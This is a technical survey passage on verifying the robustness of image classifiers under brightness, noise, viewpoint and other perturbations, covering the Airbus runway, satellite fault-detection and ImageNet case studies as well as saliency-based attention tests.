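The table shows results for the 1,097 images that Elboher and colleagues finished analyzing within their limit of 80 hours per image. Another 48 images exceeded the limit.

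| Noise limit | Brightness limit | Label proved to hold | Counterexample | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 14 | 829 | 254 |

With no noise, the label held for 87% of the images under brightness changes of up to 0.5, half the full scale. With noise of up to 0.05 and no brightness change, Marabou could prove this for only 21%. Adding brightness changes to that noise raised the number of counterexamples from 325 to 533, so brightness changes matter more when combined with noise than alone. Contrast changes were about as harmful as brightness changes. The label held for 839 of the 1,145 images with a contrast limit of 0.5, and for 241 with a limit of 0.9.

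The definitions partly explain why noise did more damage. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the patterns that a noise limit of 0.1 allows, so noise can never do less harm than brightness at the same limit. The definitions don't determine the size of the gap, which was 14 proofs for noise against 1,073 for brightness. Elboher and colleagues relate noise to camera sensors and lighting conditions, but Marabou searches for the worst possible pattern, which random sensor noise might almost never produce.

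Robustness to noise also does not reliably predict robustness to other perturbations. Paterson and colleagues compared two networks on a speed-limit sign. Both failed at a noise level of 0.002, but one tolerated haze of up to 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other tolerated only 0.225.

Unlike Munakata and colleagues' perturbation layers, the formula used in the brightness proofs does not clip pixel values at black and white. The images these proofs cover therefore keep detail in their brightest areas, which would merge into plain white in a badly overexposed photograph. This makes the results for the largest limits weak evidence about real overexposure.

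### What the Airbus map leaves out

Each proof certifies a CR region around the unaltered image. Each failed range is mixed, not MR, because it includes the unaltered image. The map does not show how much of a failed range changes the label. The brightness ranges are symmetric, so if brightening by 0.1 changes the label, the map records a failure at 0.1 even if the image can become much darker without changing the label.

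Exact enumeration could probably have filled these gaps for brightness and contrast. Each has only one parameter, so its perturbations lie on a line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur divided such a line into all its linear pieces in about six seconds for their largest image classifier. Marabou's brightness proofs took between 70 and 84 seconds on average, and each covered only one range. A complete list of CR and MR intervals might have taken less time than a single proof. For noise, which has 1,024 free inputs, no current method can enumerate the regions of a network this large.

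### A satellite fault detector with a sampled envelope

The Airbus perturbations fit into an extra network layer, but many classifiers receive their input from ordinary software. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) examined a system that detects faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that control its orientation. Software processes a series of speed and friction measurements, finds when the friction jumps, and collects the sizes of the jumps in a histogram. Two small networks, with ten hidden units each, then classify the histograms, one for a fault called C and the other for a fault called D. Both distinguish three levels of urgency.

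Marabou can fully verify networks this small, but the perturbations apply to the measurements, not the histograms. Longuet and colleagues wanted to cover random noise, sensor drift, missing data and changes of scale. They knew of no tool that could compute all the histograms the software might produce from the altered measurements.

They therefore used a sample of ten altered copies of each series. They ran the software on each copy and recorded the lowest and highest value in every histogram bin. These limits define a box that they call an envelope, and Marabou checked whether every histogram in it gets the original label.

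The envelope can be wrong in two ways. An altered series may produce a histogram outside the envelope, where the proof does not apply. The envelope may also contain histograms that no altered series could produce, so a counterexample may be impossible in practice. Marabou's result is sound for the envelope but does not prove anything about the complete system.

Ten copies is a small sample. If the value in a bin varied continuously and at random, an eleventh copy would have a 2/11 (18%) chance of falling outside the range of the first ten in that bin alone. The true figure may be lower because weak noise often produces similar histograms. Longuet and colleagues found that using 100 copies widened the envelope by only about 2% and took about nine times as long. This suggests that ten copies give an envelope of roughly the right size, but they report no confidence level for it, whereas the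 sampling tests for boxes do provide one.

Monotonicity is also no longer guaranteed, because each strength has its own sampled envelope, and the envelope for strong noise might not contain the one for weak noise. For changes of scale, the sampled strengths ranged from roughly half the maximum to the maximum, so smaller changes may not be covered.

### Robustness rates and certified conditions

The robustness rate is the share of correctly classified series whose label stays the same across the whole envelope. At similar signal-to-noise ratios, the rate was highest for uniform noise, lower for Gaussian noise and lowest for Poisson noise. Sensor drift had little effect. Missing data also had little effect for most classes, even when half the measurements were gone. Changing the scale by more than 2% greatly reduced the rate.

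Much of that reduction came from confusion between levels of urgency. When Longuet and colleagues counted only confusion between "fault" and "no fault", the rates improved for every perturbation. By this measure, the networks were fairly robust to changes of scale. But under strong Poisson noise, the share of series for which the network might miss a fault reached 100%.

They also certified regions that do not surround a particular series. For the lowest urgency of fault C, for example, they set an upper limit for each bin and required a weighted sum of the bins to lie between 1.32 and 1.83. Marabou proved that every histogram that meets these conditions gets this label, though the conditions exclude 11% of the class's known histograms. They found similar conditions for the highest urgency of fault C and for the absence of fault C, but none for the middle level or for fault D.

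These certificates don't depend on the sampled envelopes. The satellite could check each new histogram against the conditions to determine what label the network will give, whatever disturbed the measurements. This check would not show that the histogram is accurate.

### Semantic maps of ImageNet networks

Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, mapped networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs. They rendered 100 computer models of objects from ten classes, varying the camera's angle around each object from 0° to 360° and its elevation from −10° to 90°. A grid with steps of 3° gave about 4,000 images per object, and they plotted the network's confidence in the correct class at each point.

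Unlike a map of CR and MR regions, these "network semantic maps" have no unaltered image and show confidence instead of the label. A class can have the highest score even when its confidence is low. They also give no guarantee between grid points.

Hamdi and Ghanem's maps revealed pockets of failure inside areas of high confidence, which they call "semantic traps". These resemble the enclaves that a boundary search can miss. The traps were clearest in InceptionV3, the most accurate of their four networks. For one teapot, a small turn of the camera reduced the network's confidence from 100% to almost zero, although people in their laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

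A grid becomes impractical with more parameters, since 180 steps for each of eight parameters would require about 10^18 images. Hamdi and Ghanem therefore also grew boxes from chosen starting points. At each step, their program moves the sides to keep the average confidence high inside the box and, in two of the three versions, low just outside it. To find an adversarial box, where the network fails, the program applies the same procedure to one minus the confidence.

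The program estimates these averages from the corners alone. With one parameter, it approximates the area under the confidence curve f between a and b as

(b − a)(f(a) + f(b))/2.

A box can therefore grow over a trap without changing the estimate. In the example with darkening θ and patch density φ, suppose a box grows evenly from (0.4, 0.6) until it covers θ from 0.05 to 0.75 and φ from 0.1 to 1. Its corners keep the label throughout, but the final box contains the tip of the triangle where the label changes. Neither the robust nor the adversarial boxes are certificates, since either kind may contain exceptions.

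### The volume ratio and its weaknesses

To compare networks, Hamdi and Ghanem defined the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio (SRVR), the average volume of the robust boxes divided by the volume of the parameter space. They averaged over all 100 objects, four fixed starting points and three versions of the program.

| Network | SRVR | Wrong first guesses on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 43.45% |
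| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 22.55% |

InceptionV3 had the fewest errors but the lowest SRVR, so accuracy did not predict robustness to the camera's position. ResNet50 ranked first for robustness, but Hamdi and Ghanem may have favoured it by choosing objects that a ResNet recognised with an average confidence of at least 0.1.

The SRVR is also not the share of the parameter space where the network succeeds. In the two-pixel example, 40% of the range keeps the label. A starting point in the shorter CR interval gives a box of length 0.1, one in the longer interval gives 0.3, and one in the MR interval gives none. With random starting points, the SRVR is

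0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.1,

or 10%. The score is lower when failures divide the robust area into separate pieces, even if its total size stays the same.

### Later viewpoint studies

The closest recent work is *MAPS* (2026), which varies the background, camera and lighting of rendered objects. The confidence of current vision models still depends strongly on these parameters, and the pattern differs from model to model. *LychSim* (2026) uses an optimiser to find camera positions where an image segmentation model does badly, so it finds individual weak points rather than regions.

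In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for views where a slight turn of the camera greatly changes a model's internal description of the image. On images from videos of real objects, the widely used model CLIP named the object correctly in 78.6% of stable views, 68.5% of unstable views from unusual angles, and 48.4% of "accidental" views, which hide the object's shape, such as a painting seen from the side.

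Nine models agreed little on which unusual views were unstable, with an average overlap of 0.12 between two models' lists, where 1 means identical lists. A map of one current model may therefore be a poor guide to another. Hamdi and Ghanem had earlier found gaps that their four networks shared, and suspected that ImageNet lacked pictures from those angles. The two results are compatible because the four networks had the same training data and the nine later models did not.

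Large vision-language models have had similar problems. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 often failed on such images, while Gemini 1.5 did very well. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) found weaknesses in simple object recognition across 21 models when an object's position, size or orientation changed. Developers have since released much stronger models, so these failure rates are out of date.

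### Common findings and missing tests

The Airbus, satellite and ImageNet studies all found that a classifier can do well on ordinary test data and still fail under modest changes to its input. The Airbus and satellite studies also show that tolerance varies greatly between perturbations, so a single robustness figure cannot describe it.

None of the three case studies certified an MR region. Durand and colleagues' bounds for camera movements could supply proofs for viewpoint maps, but so far they apply only to flat objects.

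Combinations of realistic changes also remain largely untested. For example, wet conditions at dusk change the brightness, contrast and reflections in a runway image together. Elboher and colleagues combined brightness only with noise, Longuet and colleagues applied one perturbation at a time, and Hamdi and Ghanem varied only the camera's position.

All three studies also generated their perturbations by computer, and none compared the resulting map with failures recorded in use. Researchers could use Airbus's video from 400 instrumented flights to check whether the classifier's label stays the same under real changes in light, and how often conditions fall outside the certified range.

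## What an unchanged label does not show

A complete map of CR and MR regions shows where the classifier gives an altered image the same label as the original. No verifier checks what the altered image contains, so the map does not show whether that label is right for it.

| What people see in the altered image | Answer in a CR region | Answer in an MR region |
|---|---|---|
| An object that fits the reference label | Correct | Wrong |
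| An object that fits another label | Wrong | Possibly correct |
| Nothing recognisable | No visible basis | No visible basis |

CR means "safe" and MR means "unsafe" only when the altered image still shows an object that fits the reference label.

### When the reference label is wrong

A classifier can be wrong about the unaltered image, like the network that labels a handwritten 4 as a 9. If the true label in the two-pixel example is 2, the classifier is provably wrong throughout the CR intervals, and slightly darkening the image corrects the label. With more than two labels, an MR region can contain both correct labels and new errors.

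If an engineer mapped all the test images for the Airbus runway classifier, about one map in seven would start from a wrong label. Elboher and colleagues excluded misclassified images, and other researchers include this restriction in their definitions. For example, the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) counts an altered image as an adversarial example only if the classifier labeled the original correctly.

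*Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) proves that a classifier's label stays the same if no label's probability changes by as much as half the gap between the top two. The top label then loses less than half the gap and any other label gains less than half, so the top label stays ahead. The paper also concludes that the label is correct, but only because it assumes that the classifier was right to begin with.

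Before deployment, an engineer who knows the true label can fix this by using it in place of the reference label in both tests. The linear programs work as before. After deployment, nobody has the true label of a new image, so a certificate computed for a live camera picture cannot rule out a stable error.

### When the content disappears

A classifier must return one of its labels even for an entirely black image. If a digit classifier labels black images "1", full darkening is a CR setting for every image with the reference label 1, even if the network classifies dark digits badly. Munakata and colleagues show an MNIST 8 that keeps its label even when brightness changes make the digit invisible. They call ranges that include such changes overestimated and unsafe.

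Running the classifier once on a black image shows which label benefits in this way. Similarly, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answer to a question about an image with the answer it gives without the image, because the first answer alone does not show whether the model used the image.

A label can also stay the same when very little of the image is left. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) repeatedly removed the pixels of CIFAR-10 images that mattered least to the network's confidence, until only 5% remained (about 51 of 1,024). People could not make out the object in what remained, but the networks classified these images as accurately as the full ones, with slightly higher average confidence.

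The surviving pixels were specific to each network. One network was 94.8% accurate on its own pixel selections, while three others were between 25.8% and 29.2% accurate on the same selections. The experiment shows that high confidence is no evidence that recognisable content remains. It doesn't show how often a label survives ordinary underexposure, because a search that can keep or remove any pixel is far more flexible than darkening.

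*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested a related weakness in four leading large models of late 2025 by giving them the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. Clues in the wording of the questions explain much of this, and an image classifier has no such clues. But the practical consequence is the same, since a correct answer does not prove that the model used the picture.

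### When the label should change

Rotating a handwritten 6 by 180° turns it into a 9. At that rotation, a classifier gets a CR certificate if it still labels the image "6" and an MR certificate if it correctly labels it "9".

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) described this kind of failure in general terms in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. A classifier is excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the input changes in a way that should change the output. They call a change "semantic" only if it alters the true label, which is narrower than the usual meaning in verification.

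They demonstrated the problem with a network that can run backwards because it discards no information until its last step. They took the 1,000 class scores from one ImageNet photograph and all the remaining internal values from another, then computed the image that would produce this combination. It looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first. They partly blame the standard training objective, which encourages a network to find enough evidence to separate the labels but not to use the remaining evidence.

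In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested a network that provably kept the correct label for 87% of MNIST test digits when every pixel could change by up to 0.4. Within that limit, they altered 100 digits with a program and 50 by hand, trying to turn each into a different digit. They then asked 40 people to label samples of the results.

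People agreed on a new label for 37% of the images changed by the program and 88% of those changed by hand. The network's labels matched people's for 63% of the program's images (60% in the paper's introduction) and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof was correct, but it covered images whose true label had changed.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its label on images that an attacker has altered, can make this worse. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tested networks on 100 handmade digits from the earlier study. Adversarial training reduced agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. Training on both ordinary and invariance-based adversarial images gave 71.0% agreement, but accuracy on ordinary adversarial images was 79.0%, compared with 88.9% for adversarial training alone.

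In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started from a photograph of one object, such as a goose, and changed it towards a photograph of another, such as a dog, in steps that barely affected the network's confidence. The final image looked like a dog, but the network still labelled it "goose". Along straight lines between the starting and final images, a normally trained ResNet-50's confidence in the original label averaged 96%.

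Each line is a perturbation with one parameter, so its map could be CR along almost the whole line. The researchers also measured average confidence across triangles whose corners are one photograph and two such final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 56% to 83% for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 68% to 59% for a small vision transformer.

All these researchers designed their changes to exploit the network or alter the object. An engineer who maps named perturbations can usually predict where the true label changes. Darkening, for example, cannot turn a 3 into a 5. The obvious cases to check are large rotations and patches that add a stroke to a digit.

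### Attention robustness

Munakata and colleagues propose a second test, which asks whether the network still relies on the same pixels. They use a saliency map, a picture of how strongly each pixel influences a score. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, defines it through the gradient: a pixel is bright on the map if a small change to it would greatly change the score. For label j and an image with N pixels, the map is

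map_j(x) = filter(∂f_j/∂x₁, …, ∂f_j/∂x_N),

where the filter can be an absolute value, a local average or nothing at all.

The test compares the map for the altered image with the map an engineer would expect. Darkening should leave the map as it was, and moving the image should move the map with it. If g̃ is this expected change, the attention inconsistency is the total distance between the actual and expected maps over all labels:

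ai(x; θ) = Σ_j dist(map_j(g(θ, x)), g̃(θ, map_j(x))).

For a chosen threshold δ, a region η has one of two properties if the whole region is on the same side of the threshold:

- Attention robustness, AR(x; η, δ), holds if and only if ai(x; θ) ≤ δ for all θ in η.
- Inconsistency robustness, IR(x; η, δ), holds if and only if ai(x; θ) > δ for all θ in η.

These properties are easy to check within an activation region because each score is linear in the pixel values there, so its gradient is the same for every image in the region. If the expected map is also fixed, as it is for darkening, the inconsistency is constant across the region, and checking one sample is enough.

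For translation, the expected map moves with θ, so the distance varies within the region. With the filters and distances that Munakata and colleagues allow, the distance is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of θ. Its maximum, which determines AR, is at a corner of the region. A convex optimiser finds its minimum, which determines IR.

### What the attention search found

Munakata and colleagues ran Geometric Boundary Search on the same 60 image-perturbation combinations as in their label tests, with δ = 3.0. The attention search was much slower.

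| Classifier units | Label search: timed out | Attention search: timed out | Attention search: out of memory | Attention search: only robust regions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 14 |
| 200 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 19 |
| 400 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| 800 | 0 | 28 | 1 | 28 |
| 2,028 | 0 | 33 | 8 | 15 |
| 14,824 | 0 | 0 | 56 | 4 |

With 2,028 units, the label search finished all 60 runs, but the attention search finished only 19. With 14,824 units, both searches ran out of memory in 56 runs.

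Part of the difference arises because the scores vary continuously but the gradient jumps from one activation region to the next, so the inconsistency can cross the threshold without equalling it. The search therefore treats every region whose inconsistency is within 0.2 of the threshold as part of the border. Munakata and colleagues found that this margin made the search explore more than necessary.

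The attention test is not simply a stricter version of the label test. With 400 units, the attention search found only robust regions in 30 runs, but the label search did so in only 14. So in at least 16 runs, the label changed somewhere and the attention search found no problem. Either the saliency maps stayed within the threshold at the settings where the label changed, or the attention search never reached those settings.

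Munakata and colleagues argue that a collapsed saliency map is an early sign that the label could change. If darkening the image makes the network rely more on the background, the label may stay the same, but a patch on the background could then change it. This is plausible, since the gradient determines how a small further change affects the scores. But if a map collapses because its gradients shrink towards zero, the scores become less sensitive to small further changes.

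The evidence is a few illustrated cases. The 2022 preprint called the advantage over label robustness "demonstrated", but the published version says only that it provides "a few cases". A proper test would measure the inconsistency under single perturbations for many images and check whether it predicts label changes under combined perturbations.

### Why the threshold has no natural value

In the preprint, Munakata and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear criteria for setting the threshold. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten changes none of its labels but makes every gradient, and therefore the inconsistency, ten times as large, so a threshold of 3.0 can be stricter for one network than for another.

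The test also misses the black image in the two-pixel example. The scores are 2b + 0.1 and a, so their gradients with respect to a and b are (0, 2) and (1, 0) for every image. The inconsistency is therefore zero at every θ, which makes the whole parameter space attention robust at any threshold. A saliency map changes only when a unit inside the classifier switches, so it can stay the same even when the image has lost all its content.

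Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise a more fundamental objection in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function to every score leaves all labels and probabilities unchanged but can change the gradients arbitrarily. If we add 10 max(0, b − 0.2) to both scores in the two-pixel example, every possible image keeps its label. But at θ = 0.2 the extra term switches off, both gradients change by 10, and the inconsistency jumps from 0 to 20.

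Computing the map from differences between scores would fix this, because the added function cancels out. These differences are also linear on each activation region, so one sample would still be enough for darkening. But the threshold would still depend on the scale of the scores.

### Are saliency maps evidence of what a network uses?

The best recent evidence in favour comes from networks with a known shortcut. *Cluster Paths* (2025) examined a network that had learned to recognise animals by a coloured square in the image. When the square was red or blue, the colours that indicated the label, four attribution methods, including the plain gradient, assigned almost all the importance to the square. Two other kinds of analysis also found that the network relied on the colour.

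Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, partly defend the grainy look of gradient maps, arguing that it reflects the network's real reliance on fine detail. When they trained networks with smoother versions of the ReLU function, the maps became smoother, as their theory predicted. Smoothing a map afterwards makes it easier to read but less faithful to the network.

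*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that a gradient measures local sensitivity, which doesn't establish that the highlighted pixels are enough to support the decision. It also cites a 2018 finding that convincing saliency maps can fail to reflect the network's parameters. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that the performance of gradient methods depends considerably on whether they explain raw scores, as the attention test does, or probabilities.

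Maps of where a label holds and where it changes may not help people. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020), workers tried to guess which wrong label a network had given an image. Seeing visual explanations made their guesses less accurate on average.

These findings are compatible. Gradient maps can expose a strong shortcut in an ordinarily trained network, but no theorem links a stable map to a sound decision. The attention test also has a version of the reference-label problem, because it measures only change from the original map. Munakata and colleagues motivate the test with a network that tells huskies from wolves by the background. Such a network passes if it relies on the background in both the original and the altered image, because its map stays the same. The network with the coloured squares could pass in the same way.

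### Limiting the map to what people can recognise

A simpler remedy is to restrict the parameter space before verification. People label altered versions of the image, and the engineer keeps only the settings at which people still recognise the original object. If people could recognise the two-pixel image up to θ = 0.4, the CR interval that includes the black image would disappear from the map, and the CR share would fall from 40% to 25%.

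Tramèr and colleagues show why no general formula can set this limit. Suppose a distance measure always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every image perfectly, by giving each image the label of its nearest example. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

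A map of one image needs much less. A grid of 20 brightness levels and 20 patch densities has 400 pictures, so five people per picture would give 2,000 answers, half as many as Tramèr and colleagues collected. The engineer has to assume that people's answers don't change unexpectedly between grid points, and has to repeat the work for other images or choose a cautious limit for all of them.

The limit also depends on the question people are asked. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), people saw images resembling television static that networks had labelled as objects. Given a label such as "robin", they could often pick out the matching image. A question that forces people to choose a digit may therefore produce a wider limit than one that allows "none of these", which Tramèr and colleagues include in their definition of the true label.

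People and networks also lose information at different rates. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) compared them on facial expressions with most of the picture hidden. The network did better than people when 6% of the pixels were visible. With more than 45% visible, people made no mistakes, while the network was right about 60% of the time. A limit based on people can therefore exclude dark images that a network classifies correctly from faint differences in pixel values. Excluding them makes the map smaller but leaves its certificates valid.

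The human answers also give the true label at each setting, so they reveal a wrong reference label and show where the label should change. The attention test does neither, and it takes far more computation than the label search. Its saliency maps are still useful for finding a network that gives the right answer because of the background, which human labels cannot reveal. An engineer can check for this in the map of the unaltered image before any search begins.
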